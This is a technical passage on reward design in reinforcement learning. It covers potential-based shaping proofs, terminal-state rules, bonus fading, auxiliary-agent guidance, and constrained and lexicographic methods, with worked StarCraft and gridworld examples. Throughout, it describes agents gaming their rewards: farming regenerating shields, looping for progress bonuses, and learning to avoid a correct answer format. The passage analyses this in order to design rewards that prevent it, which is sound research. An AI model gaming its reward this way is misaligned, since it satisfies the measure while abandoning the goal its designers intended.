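Olaleye and colleagues tried to stop related rewards from counting twice. Their method, WAS-PO, removes the correlations between rewards before applying the designer's weights, but this can turn a reward into a penalty. With weights of 1 and 0.3, the less important reward ends up with a negative weight once the correlation exceeds 0.55. In one mathematics experiment, the rewards for correctness and format had a correlation of about 0.98. The model learned to avoid the correct format, and the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. In tool-calling tasks with three or four rewards, WAS-PO earned almost 4 percent more training reward than GDPO but was slightly less accurate on new problems.

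### Putting the goal first

Normalising each reward separately gives the rewards a similar influence on the update, whether they are for reaching the goal or collecting a bonus. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) describes GDPO as "a form of implicit reward weighting". Designers therefore still have to decide how much each reward should count. In *Quark Medical Alignment*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) bring the rewards for a medical question-answering model to a common scale and then adjust their weights, partly to give priority to risk.

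Liu and colleagues put correctness first more directly by giving the bonus for a short answer only if the answer was also correct. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way with GDPO scored 57.7 percent on AIME, compared with 53.1 percent when every short answer earned the bonus. The share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent, still far below the 85.6 percent before training. With GRPO, the same change raised accuracy from 50.2 to 53.3 percent.

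In the group of four, this rule would remove every bonus, because the only correct attempt didn't earn one. The correct attempt would then have an advantage of +1.73 under both GRPO and GDPO, and each wrong attempt −0.58. If several attempts were correct, the bonuses would still rank them, but no wrong attempt could have a higher advantage than a correct one.

The rule also brings back part of the sparse-reward problem, because the model learns nothing from a question if all four attempts are wrong.

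## Can a bonus guide learning without changing the best behaviour?

An agent that always fails gets no guidance from bonuses given only for successful attempts. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes *potential-based shaping*, which adds a bonus that an agent can earn even on failed attempts, and proves that this bonus never changes which policy is best.

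### A score for every state

The designer first gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. A higher number usually marks a state that seems closer to the goal, but any function of the state will do. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives a bonus of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

in addition to the ordinary reward. Apart from the factor γ, this is the change in the score, so the agent earns points when the score rises and loses them when it falls. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of humanoid robots learning to walk, contrasts this with the more common approach of paying out the score itself at every step.

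To see why the best policy stays the same, add up the bonuses over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each one as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it again. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. This cancelling, called *telescoping*, continues to the end, and after T steps only two terms are left:

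γ^T · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode never ends, γ^T shrinks to zero and the first term disappears, provided the potentials stay within fixed limits. If the episode does end, the designer sets the potential of the last state to zero, which also removes the term. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it depends only on the starting state, which the agent can't influence. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of the policies doesn't change.

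### Shields that no longer pay

In the StarCraft battles, agents collected reward by repeatedly damaging shields that grow back. Suppose the designer replaces the reward for damage with a potential equal to minus the sum of the enemy's remaining health and shield. As a small example, suppose the enemy is a single Zealot with 100 points of health and 50 of shield, each event takes one step, and γ is 0.99.

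| Event | Remaining points | Ordinary damage bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stalkers drain the shield | 150 → 100 | +50 | 0.99 × (−100) + 150 = +51 |
| The shield grows back | 100 → 150 | 0 | 0.99 × (−150) + 100 = −48.5 |
| Nothing happens | 150 → 150 | 0 | 0.99 × (−150) + 150 = +1.5 |
| The Stalkers kill the weakened Zealot | 100 → 0 | +100 | 0 + 100 = +100 |

Damage still earns points at once, so the agent still gets early guidance. But when the shield grows back, the agent loses nearly all it earned. The discounted totals show what this does to farming:

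| What the Stalkers do | Ordinary damage bonuses | Potential-based bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Drain the shield, then kill | 149 | 150 |
| Drain the shield again and again, for ever | 2,513 | 150 |
| Never attack | 0 | 150 |

With the ordinary bonus, farming is worth far more than a quick kill, even after adding 200 points for the win. The potential-based bonus totals 150 points, which is −Φ(s₀), for all three plans, so their scores differ only in the reward for winning.

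The bonuses can still appear to reward the wrong behaviour. Each lap of draining and regrowing earns a net 51 − 48.5 = 2.5 points, and waiting earns 1.5 points per step. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) corrects the common claim that a loop generates no shaping reward. Both the individual steps and a whole lap can earn something. The theorem means only that no policy can raise its total discounted return from the bonuses by looping. An agent that loops collects its 150 points a little at a time, while an agent that kills the Zealot gets them in two steps.

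Undiscounted totals are therefore misleading. Over 1,000 steps, a farming agent would collect 1,250 points, while an agent that kills the Zealot immediately would collect only 151. A designer who saw these totals might conclude that the shaping had failed.

The γ in the bonus must also be the same as the γ in training. If a designer computes the bonuses with 0.99 but trains the agent with 0.999, waiting forever is worth 1.5/(1 − 0.999) = 1,500 points. A quick kill with the win is worth about 351, so the best policy is to stand still. A training program that raises γ as the agent learns, as OpenAI Five's did, would have to update the bonus as well.

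Leaving γ out of the formula also breaks the guarantee. If the Stalkers drain a shield now and it grows back 20 steps later, the bonus Φ(s′) − Φ(s) first gives them 50 points and later takes away 50. Discounting reduces the later loss to about 41 points, so each cycle gives them a net gain of about 9.

### Is this the only safe bonus?

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a bonus depends on the state, the action and the next state, and can't be written as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any Φ, then there is some game (a set of transition probabilities and ordinary rewards) in which adding the bonus makes a worse policy score highest. So a designer who knows nothing about the game can safely add only potential-based bonuses.

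A bonus without the form described in the theorem can still be harmless in some games. The Pacman agents that earned 10 points for each pellet had such a bonus and won almost every time. The layout of the maze made the bonus safe, and a designer who knows the layout can rely on it.

The 1999 proof assumes that any state might lead to any other, but most designers at least know that an agent can't jump across the map. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) proved that even if the designer can rule out many moves, potential-based bonuses remain the only safe ones, as long as the agent might be able to choose between any two states that could come next. Their proof covers episodes that never end, with γ below 1. A designer who knows the transition probabilities exactly can safely use other bonuses too. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward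 Learning*, by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

### Where the episode ends

After a victory the enemy has no health left, so the potential is zero without any special rule. After a defeat the enemy still has health, so the designer has to set the final potential to zero. If the Zealot kills the Stalkers while it still has all 150 points of its health, the agent earns 0 + 150 = 150 points on the last step for losing the fight.

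Getting 150 points for dying gives the agent no advantage, because it would have got the same 150 points by winning or by waiting. Leaving the potential at −150 would cause trouble. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One is worth nothing and has a potential of 1,000, while the other is worth 100 points and has a potential of 10. From a starting state with zero potential, going to the worthless state earns 1,000γ and going to the good one earns 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the worthless state for any γ above about 0.1.

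Grześ had earlier proposed cancelling the bonus on the last step. That doesn't solve the problem, because the states just before the end can have the same difference in potential. The final state's potential has to be zero, so that the last step subtracts whatever bonus the agent has gained on the way there. Giving all final states the same potential also works if there is no discounting.

The rule matters even for bonuses that already look safe. In the large StarCraft battles described earlier, a cautious plan that never won could earn more than a bold plan that won 30 percent of the time. Subtracting points when enemies recover would stop farming in those battles, but the cautious plan would still earn more. If the potential instead starts at −5 and is zero at the end of every battle, both plans get 5 points in bonuses. A win adds 8 points, so the bold plan earns 7.4 points on average and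 the cautious one earns 5.

Grześ's rule applies to any state in which an episode stops, including one where time runs out, but the same state keeps its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. This is right when the time limit is part of the game, as in StarCraft battles where running out of time is a defeat. But if a program cuts games short and uses bootstrapping, so that the agent learns as if the game went on, the last state is not an ending and should keep its potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, calculate that if a program keeps the potential but does nothing else, the error is at most γ^T times the largest absolute potential, where T is the number of steps. With their limit of 324 steps and a γ of 0.99, the error is at most about 4 percent of that potential. With a limit of 1,000 steps and a γ of 0.999, it would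 be at most 37 percent.

### Why a safe bonus can still slow learning down

The theorem covers the best policy but not how quickly an agent finds it. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved how the bonuses affect Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of *Q-values*. A Q-value, Q(s, a), estimates the return from taking action a in state s.

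Imagine two learners. One starts with a table of zeros and receives the bonuses. The other gets no bonuses, but starts with the value Φ(s) for every action in state s. After a step with reward r, Q-learning corrects its estimate by a fraction of the error

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. For the first learner, the reward includes the bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). For the second, the starting values add γΦ(s′) to the middle term and subtract Φ(s) through the last one. The errors are equal, so both tables change by the same amount. After any sequence of steps, the second learner's estimates are still exactly Φ(s) higher than the first's.

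That difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect a learner that chooses by comparing actions. The usual rules for choosing actions do this, whether they always take the action with the highest estimate or take better actions with higher probability. A designer who uses a table can therefore skip the bonuses and write the potentials into the table before training. The equivalence is less certain with neural networks, and Bahrpeyma warns against assuming it there.

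So a potential is an initial guess at the returns, and a bad guess can hinder learning. In the Zealot example, every action in the opening state would start at −150. If the Stalkers happen to wait for a step, the error is −148.5 + 150 = 1.5, the same 1.5 points that the shaped agent earns for doing nothing. This raises the estimate for waiting above the estimates for all the untried actions, so a learner that always took the action with the highest estimate would keep waiting forever.

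Most learners sometimes act at random, which eventually gets them out of such a trap. Wiewiora cites results showing that, in tasks where the agent has to reach a goal, the time before it first gets there can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the starting values are too low. If the values are too high, and actions always have the same result, the time grows only polynomially, because whatever the agent tries turns out worse than it estimated, so it tries something else.

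A designer could raise the potential of every state except the final ones by 150. Waiting would then earn nothing, but a kill would move the agent from a potential of 50 to one of 0. The agent would lose 50 points, which the 200 points for winning would have to offset. The best policy is the same with either potential, but Bahrpeyma, Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that adding a constant to the potential improved the training of neural networks.

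The scale of the potential matters for similar reasons. Multiplying a poor potential by a hundred never changes the best policy, but it gives the learner larger errors to correct. If each update corrects a tenth of the remaining error, an estimate that starts 10 points too high needs 22 updates to come within 1 point of the true value, and one that starts 1,000 points too high needs 66, even if nothing else changes in the meantime.

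### Distances to a goal behind lava

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested how far the theorem carries over to training. Their agent had to cross a 9×9 grid from one corner to the goal in the opposite corner. A wall blocked the way in one task and a line of lava in the other, each with a single gap. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward. The agent earned up to 1 point for reaching the goal, and less the longer it took.

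The agent had no memory and saw only a patch of 7×7 or 5×5 squares. Khabibullaev and Dandekar changed only the reward, registered their comparisons in advance, and trained ten agents for each condition, 160 in all. The table gives the results for the lava task with the 7×7 view. Deaths are shown as the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 of 3 million training steps.

| Bonus | Average success during training | Success at the end | Early deaths |
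|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 76% | 22.5% |
| Potential: straight-line distance | 45% | 61% | 53.3% |
| Potential: shortest open path | 84% | 93% | 28.9% |
| Progress, with no loss for retreating | 0% | 0% | 7.7% |

The last bonus used the same straight-line distance as the second, but the agent lost nothing when it moved away from the goal. None of the 20 agents with this bonus learned either task. Stepping back and forth between two squares takes six actions, including the turns, and earns up to 0.118 points. Repeating this for ever is worth about 2 points, more than the reward for reaching the goal. The agents looped in almost every test episode, much as the bicycle had circled in 1998.

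In theory, neither potential changes the best behaviour, but only the shortest-path potential helped. Without a bonus, agents soon stopped dying but often failed to find the gap. The shortest open path leads through the gap, while the straight line to the goal often leads into the lava. The shortest-path potential's advantage over no bonus was barely significant with the larger view but clearer with the smaller one, where average success was 79 percent, compared with 44 percent without a bonus. However, the program computed the shortest path from the full map, which the agent never saw, so the bonus also gave the agent information about the route.

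The early deaths come from the rule that final states have a potential of zero. The other potentials here are negative, so stepping into lava raises the potential and earns a bonus. Halfway along the route, the straight-line potential gives about 0.5 points for stepping into lava, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Over a whole episode, the bonuses add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so the best policy still avoids lava. But an agent that has just started learning hasn't yet learned what rewards it loses by dying, and more than half of the early episodes with this bonus ended in lava. These deaths matter little in a simulation, but a robot learning in the real world would break more often.

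In the easier task with the wall and the smaller view, agents without a bonus succeeded an average of 94 percent of the time during training, compared with 82 percent for the straight-line potential and 65 percent for the shortest-path potential. The difference between no bonus and the shortest-path potential is uncertain because it comes mostly from three of the ten agents, which went in loops until time ran out and never learned. In those runs, an episode that timed out collected 2.5 to 2.8 points in undiscounted reward, while one that reached the goal collected about 2.1.

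That looks like the small rewards for waiting in the Zealot example. To test this, Khabibullaev and Dandekar raised the potential by 1, which turned those rewards into small penalties. Two of ten agents still never learned, so the rewards can't be the whole explanation, and the cause remains unknown. The tasks were small, and they used only one algorithm with one group of settings. Their program also rescaled the rewards during training, which they name as another possible cause.

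### Potentials that change during training

The best potential for a state would be the return that an optimal policy gets from there. A designer who knew that wouldn't need to train an agent, but the agent's own estimates improve as it learns, and it is tempting to use them. Early proofs assumed that the potential of a state never changes. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, removed this assumption. If Φₜ is the potential in use at step t, the bonus becomes

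F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

The sum still telescopes, because each step adds a number for arriving in a state and the next step subtracts the same number for leaving it. The equivalence with starting values no longer applies, because a program sets starting values only once.

A designer can easily break this pairing by accident, because many algorithms store past steps and learn from them again later. Suppose the program stored the step in which the Stalkers drained the shield, and the designer then doubled all potentials. Ignoring discounting, the original bonus was −100 + 150 = +50. If the program updates only the potential of the state the agent arrived in, the bonus becomes −200 + 150 = −50, and the agent learns that hitting the enemy was a mistake. If it updates both potentials, the bonus becomes −200 + 300 = +100. Bahrpeyma explains that updating both is sound at any given moment, but the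 agent then learns from a reward that keeps changing, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will settle on a good policy.

Bahrpeyma also limits what the guarantee covers. If the potential depends on the agent's own estimates, the proof applies only to a larger problem whose state includes those estimates, so it doesn't show that the best policy in the original game is preserved. The theorem also covers only bonuses added to a task reward that stays in place. When a learned reward replaces the original one, as often happens in training from human feedback, there may be no original reward left to preserve, and any guarantee needs its own proof.

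### Bonuses that depend on the action

A potential adds the same amount to the value of every action in a state, so it can't directly favour one of them. Several researchers have tried making the potential depend on the action too, but then the program has to correct for the potential when the agent chooses an action. One popular way of converting arbitrary advice into an action-dependent potential turned out to change the best policy.

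*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADOPS, a method that estimates the returns from the goal reward and the bonuses separately, and changes a bonus only when it would reverse the agent's choice. Suppose one action is worth 5 points in goal reward and nothing in bonuses, while another is worth 4 in goal reward and 3 in bonuses. The agent would wrongly choose the second action, because its total is 7. ADOPS lowers that action's bonus until the total is just under 5. The second action still earns more in bonuses than the first, which potential-based shaping would not allow.

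The proof assumes that the estimates are accurate and that the learning algorithm doesn't settle on a policy when a small change would clearly improve it. Estimates are poor early in training, so one version, called ADOPES, introduces the corrections gradually.

Forbes and colleagues tested the method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards are so rare that agents usually need a bonus for seeing unfamiliar screens. An older method, from *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, lets the agent collect such bonuses and subtracts them all on the last step. Because the last step is heavily discounted, the subtraction has to be enlarged to compensate. With a γ of 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, a bonus from the first step is subtracted at about 23,000 times its original size. In single test runs, agents trained this way never scored a point.

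Subtracting each bonus one step later avoided the explosion, but those agents scored lower than agents with the plain novelty bonus, which doesn't guarantee that the best policy is preserved. All versions of ADOPS scored higher than the older methods that do preserve it. Over 20 runs each, ADOPES also did significantly better than the plain bonus. These results come from one hard game, and the older methods had worked well in small grids with short episodes.

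### Several agents

When several agents learn at once, the best policy for one depends on what the others do. The usual counterpart of an optimal policy is then a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) proves that potential-based bonuses leave the equilibria unchanged and are still equivalent to a choice of starting values. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) proves the same about equilibria when each agent has its own potential. It also proves the converse, that any other form of bonus can change the equilibria in some game.

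Final states need zero potential here too. Grześ shows this with a two-step game for two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe route, worth 9 points, and a risky one. On the risky route, the agents get 10 points if their next actions match and lose 10 if they don't. A mismatch is never an equilibrium, because the first agent would do better on the safe route. But if the designer gives the mismatch a potential of 100 and doesn't reset it to zero at the end, that outcome is worth 90 points without discounting, and neither agent gains by changing its action.

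Even with correct potentials, the bonuses can affect which equilibrium the agents reach. This game has two equilibria, one worth 10 points and one worth 9. The theorem guarantees that both remain and that no new ones appear, but a bonus changes what the agents try first, so it may lead them to either.

A shared reward also makes it hard to tell what each agent contributed. A *difference reward* addresses this by comparing the team's result with an estimate of what it would have been without that agent. *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) combines difference rewards with potential-based bonuses in two ways. The first uses that estimate as the potential, and the second adds a bonus based on a designer's potential to the difference reward. With the second, agents learned up to 23.8 times faster than with difference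 rewards alone, or reached joint policies up to 196 percent better. These best cases depended on a designer who already knew something useful about the task.

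## Can bonuses be withdrawn, or kept apart from the goal?

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but it restricts the form of the bonus. A designer who wants other bonuses can withdraw them during training or keep them separate from the goal reward instead of adding them to it. Keeping them separate also avoids a limitation of weighted sums, as three policies for the battle game illustrate.

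### What a weighted sum can select

Suppose the agent can choose between policies A, B and C, and a kill is worth 1 point. The last three columns give the return for different values of a win.

| Policy | Games won | Kills per game | Win worth 11 | Win worth 12.5 | Win worth 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2 | 11.9 | 13.25 | 14.6 |
| B | 60% | 6 | 12.6 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| C | 10% | 12 | 13.1 | 13.25 | 13.4 |

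B is best only if a win is worth between 12 and about 13.3 points. Below that range the agent plays C, and above it the agent plays A. Raising the reward for a win from 11 to 14 points therefore raises the agent's win rate from 10% to 90%. A designer who tried only 10 and 15 points would never see the agent play B.

Suppose B wins only half its games. It scores higher than A only if a win is worth less than 10 points, and higher than C only if a win is worth more than 15. No weight satisfies both conditions, so no weighted sum selects B. Yet A gets fewer kills than B, and C wins less often, so neither is better than B on both measures.

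A policy lies on the *Pareto front* if no available policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. All three policies lie on it, including the weaker version of B. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) point out in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that weighted sums can reach only part of the front.

The weaker B is no longer on the front if the agent may toss a coin before each game to choose between A and C, because on average this mixture also wins half its games and gets seven kills to B's six. But a weighted sum can't single out the mixture either. If a win is worth 12.5 points, A, C and every mixture of the two earn 13.25 points, so the agent has no reason to prefer an even split. At any other weight, it does best by always playing A or always playing C. A designer who wants the agent to win at least half its games, and otherwise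 to get as many kills as possible, therefore can't express that goal as a weight.

### Fading the bonus out

The simplest way to withdraw a bonus is to shrink it to zero during training. For the agent at the enemy camp, with γ = 0.99 and a 10-point win, marching becomes the best policy once the reward for a kill falls below 10/15.6, or about 0.64 points. The agent still has to discover that marching is better. If it has spent all its training at the camp and never won, it faces the sparse-reward problem again once the bonus reaches zero.

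Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, leave the reward unchanged and gradually remove the bonuses' influence on the agent's choices. They started from a flaw in a 2015 method by Harutyunyan and colleagues that was meant to turn any advice (a rule that gives points for certain actions in certain states) into potential-based bonuses.

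The 2015 method learns a potential Φ(s, a) for every state and action while the agent trains. It counts each point of advice as −1, and Φ estimates the discounted total of these negative points. The bonus is the usual difference, γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a).

Suppose γ is 0.9 and some bad advice gives 1 point for every step the agent waits at the camp. The value of Φ for waiting settles at −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. Each step of waiting then earns a bonus of 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 point, so the agent has the same incentive to stay at the camp as if the designer had added the advice directly to the reward.

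Telescoping doesn't prevent this, because the term that remains, −Φ(s, a), depends on the action. It adds 10 points to the value of waiting and nothing to the value of marching. To cancel it, the agent has to add the current Φ(s, a) whenever it compares actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues believed that adding the initial Φ was enough, so no correction would be needed if every Φ started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues show that the initial Φ is enough only for the first step.

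In a test on a four-square grid, with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal, agents trained with the 2015 method never settled on the shortest route, while agents that used the correction, adding the current Φ, did. With good advice, though, the corrected agents learned more slowly than agents without any advice, because the potential of a recommended action keeps falling during training. An agent's estimate of the action's value might include bonuses from when Φ was −2, while the correction uses the latest value of −5. The recommended action then looks 3 points worse than it is.

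Their own method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), keeps two separate estimates. Q(s, a) estimates the return from the goal reward alone, and Φ(s, a) tracks the advice as before. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The number ξ starts at 1 and falls by the same amount after each episode until it reaches zero. After that, the advice has no influence, and the agent is an ordinary learner with the usual convergence guarantees.

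PIES agents found the shortest route in the small grid even with bad advice. With good advice, they learned faster than agents without advice, both in a 20×20 grid and when balancing a pole on a cart. But Behboudian and colleagues chose the speed of fading to suit the advice. In the small grid, bad advice faded over five episodes and good advice over 50. Designers usually don't know in advance how good the advice is, so they would have to try several speeds. The tasks were also very easy by today's standards, and an untrained agent could reach the goal in every grid by chance.

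### Letting a second agent collect the bonuses

Action Guidance, the method for which Huang and Ontañón ran their μRTS experiments, fades out guidance too, but the guidance comes from a second learner:

1. The program trains two agents together. The main agent receives only the goal reward, such as the match result. The auxiliary agent receives the shaped reward, with all its bonuses.
2. At each step, one of the two chooses the action. At first this is the auxiliary agent 95 percent of the time, so the games soon contain useful behaviour, such as building soldiers and attacking.
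3. Both agents learn from all the games, each from its own reward. Since the main agent didn't choose most of the actions, the algorithm weights each action by how likely the main agent was to choose it, relative to the agent that did. It limits this ratio so that no single update is too large.
4. After a set period, the auxiliary agent's share of the choices starts to fall, usually to zero.

The main agent receives no bonuses, so it has no incentive to repeat the actions that earn them. It encounters wins earlier than it would by playing at random, because the auxiliary agent sometimes wins while pursuing bonuses.

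The table shows average match results against the weak opponent, on a scale from −1 to 1, with the spread over ten training runs. The shaped reward again gives 5 points for a win and 7 for a combat unit. Some versions skipped an update whenever the games collected for it contained no reward.

| Training method | All updates | Skipping updates without reward |
|---|---|---|
| Match result only | −0.07 ± 0.03 | −0.05 ± 0.03 |
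| Shaped reward | 0.08 ± 0.17 | not tested |
| Guidance, slow fade | 0.11 ± 0.35 | 0.52 ± 0.35 |
| Guidance, fast fade | −0.06 ± 0.04 | −0.05 ± 0.03 |
| Guidance, fading only to half | 0.40 ± 0.37 | 0.30 ± 0.42 |

The best guided agents averaged 0.52, compared with 0.08 for agents trained on the shaped reward. If the spread is a standard deviation, this difference is more than three times its standard error, so it's unlikely to be due to chance. Still, 0.52 is the best result from six guided versions, and the large spread means some runs went much worse than others. In a typical game, the guided agent rushed the enemy with its workers and was about to win after 440 ticks, while the agent trained on the shaped reward still hadn't won after 6,000.

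Both versions with a fast fade failed. They kept the auxiliary agent in charge for 800,000 steps and then withdrew it over another million, while the slow fade took 2 million and 7 million steps for the same two stages. Evidently the main agent hadn't learned enough to win by the time it had to play alone.

A slow fade also has a disadvantage, seen in the easier task of producing combat units. Main agents with a slow fade picked up the bonus-trained agents' habit of harvesting everything before building any combat units, even though they never received the bonus that caused it. Agents with a fast fade that skipped updates without reward learned to harvest and build at the same time. In one example, one of these agents had three combat units after 890 ticks, while a bonus-trained agent needed 1,410.

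The method requires a second network and a schedule that suits the difficulty of the task. Whether to skip updates is another choice, and its effect varied by task. With the slow fade, skipping updates raised the result in the match task from 0.11 to 0.52 but lowered the average in the production task from 8.31 to 6.96 units.

### Requiring a minimum win rate

A designer who wants the agent to win at least half its games can state that as a *constraint*. The agent then maximises kills among the policies that satisfy it. The usual algorithm turns this back into a weighted sum, but adjusts the weight during training. It maximises

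kills + λ · wins

and raises λ, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, whenever the win rate is below the target. When the win rate is above the target, it lowers λ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, describes the multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation" (*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026)).

The value of λ may never settle. In the earlier example with three policies, suppose B wins half its games and each round of training changes λ by 2.5 times the gap between the target and the win rate. λ can then alternate between 12 and 13. At 12, the agent does best with C, which wins 10 percent of its games. That is 40 percentage points below the target, so λ rises by 1. At 13, A is best and wins 90 percent, so λ falls back to 12. On average the agent wins half its games and gets seven kills per game, the same as with the coin toss. But the final policy wins either 10 or 90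 percent of its games, depending on when training stops. A neural network changes more gradually, so it may pass through mixtures of the two policies on the way.

The textbook warns of such oscillation, and of multipliers that react so slowly that the agent keeps violating the constraint. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel made the multiplier also respond to the current size of the violation and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. This method reduced oscillation in simulations but has not yet been tested on real robots.

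Even a self-adjusting multiplier can need tuning for each task. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the multiplier sets how heavily safety violations count, and an upper limit keeps it from overwhelming the task reward. The limit was the largest tested value at which agents kept more than three quarters of the return they earned with a multiplier of zero. It was 1 in one simulated task, 10 in two and 30 in another two.

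#### Learning how much a bonus should count

In the battle game, it is usually more natural to put the constraint on the goal and treat the kills as help in reaching it. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, did this with bonuses for seeing unfamiliar screens in Atari games. Their method, EIPO, maximises the game score plus the bonuses, on condition that the agent scores as well as the best policy for the score alone. That policy's score is unknown, so the program trains a second policy on the score alone for comparison. If the agent with bonuses falls behind, the multiplier gives the score more weight.

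In a small test maze, the goal was at the top, and agents earned novelty bonuses from objects that kept changing places in a bottom corridor. Agents with ordinary bonuses got distracted by the corridor. EIPO lowered the weight on the goal reward during the first half million steps, while the agent explored, and raised it again after the agent found the goal.

Across 61 Atari games, an agent with an ordinary novelty bonus had a 49 percent chance of outscoring one trained on the score alone, while an agent trained with EIPO had a 65 percent chance. Chen and colleagues tried several fixed weights for the bonus in a subset of the games, and none worked consistently. A bonus that faded on a fixed schedule did better than a constant one, but EIPO had a 59 percent chance of outscoring the fading bonus. In the shooting game Carnival, EIPO increased the influence of the bonus late in training, which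 a fading schedule would have prevented, and the score jumped.

EIPO improved results less consistently when used with another kind of novelty bonus. Chen and colleagues suspect that the multiplier's starting value and how fast it adjusts may need to be tuned to the bonus, so the method may only replace one tuning problem with a smaller one.

*Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) adapts the idea to robots, where agents trained only on the task reward often learn very little. Its method, HEPO, trains a second policy on the bonuses alone. The main agent maximises the sum of the bonuses and (1 + α) times the task reward. The weight α rises when the agent does worse at the task than the bonus-only policy, and falls when it does better. Each policy runs half the training episodes and both learn from all of them, so the method needs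 no extra episodes.

In tests on 29 simulated robot tasks with bonuses carefully designed by experts, an agent trained with HEPO had a 62 percent chance of doing better at the task than one trained only on the bonuses. An agent trained on the task reward and the bonuses added together with a fixed weight did slightly worse than one trained on the bonuses alone.

The difference was larger with poor bonuses. Twelve graduate students each designed a reward for a robot arm that had to open a cabinet, and two accidentally rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the result with the experts' reward, HEPO reached 0.94 and training on the students' rewards alone reached 0.44. HEPO was clearly better with nine of the twelve rewards.

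Potential-based shaping scored 0.00 on the same scale. Lee and colleagues conclude that its guarantee rarely holds in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee fast learning. They also used the designers' rewards directly as potentials, and a reward for a good step is not necessarily a good estimate of the return from a state.

HEPO trains two policies, which takes more memory, and there is no proof that the agent will find the best policy. Its constraint also only requires the agent to do at least as well at the task as the comparison policy. In the battle game, a policy trained only on kills stays at the camp and never wins. Every policy meets that standard, so α does not rise, and an agent with a 10-point win would stay at the camp too. EIPO has the same weakness if the policy trained only on wins never wins. A fixed target, such as winning half the games, avoids this, but the designer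 has to know that the target is achievable.

### Putting the goal strictly first

A *lexicographic* ordering ranks policies by wins and uses kills only to break ties. Of the three policies, it always ranks A first, whatever a kill is worth.

This is often too strict, since a tiny improvement in the win rate outweighs any number of kills. Tercan and Prabhu study a version with thresholds, in which a policy gets no credit for exceeding the threshold on a count. If the threshold is a win rate of 50 percent, A and the weaker version of B both reach it, and B ranks higher because it gets more kills. Thresholds can therefore select a policy that no weighted sum would. If no policy reaches the threshold, the ordering still ranks the one that wins most first, whereas a problem with the threshold as a constraint would have no solution.

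*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) turns the strict ordering into a learning algorithm. The agent keeps a separate estimate of the return for each kind of reward. In every state, it first discards all actions whose estimated return from winning is more than a small tolerance below the best. Among the remaining actions, it chooses the one with the highest estimated return from kills. Without the tolerance, kills would hardly ever affect the choice, because learned estimates are almost never exactly equal.

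In a game with finitely many states and actions, the agent provably learns a lexicographically optimal policy if, among other conditions, it keeps trying every action in every state and the tolerance is smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions. A designer generally can't know that difference beforehand.

A tolerance that is slightly too large can bring farming back. Suppose a win is worth 1, γ is 0.99, and the headquarters is 50 steps from the camp. Marching at once is worth 0.611 in wins, and waiting one step before marching is worth 0.605. With a tolerance of 0.01, the algorithm treats the two as equal and chooses waiting because it yields more kills. The agent faces the same choice at every step, so it never marches. A tolerance of 0.005 would make it march from this camp, but not from one 70 steps away.

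This agrees with a bound that Skalse and colleagues prove for larger tolerances. The eventual loss on the most important reward is at most the tolerance divided by 1 − γ. For a tolerance of 0.01 and a γ of 0.99, the bound is 1, the full value of a win.

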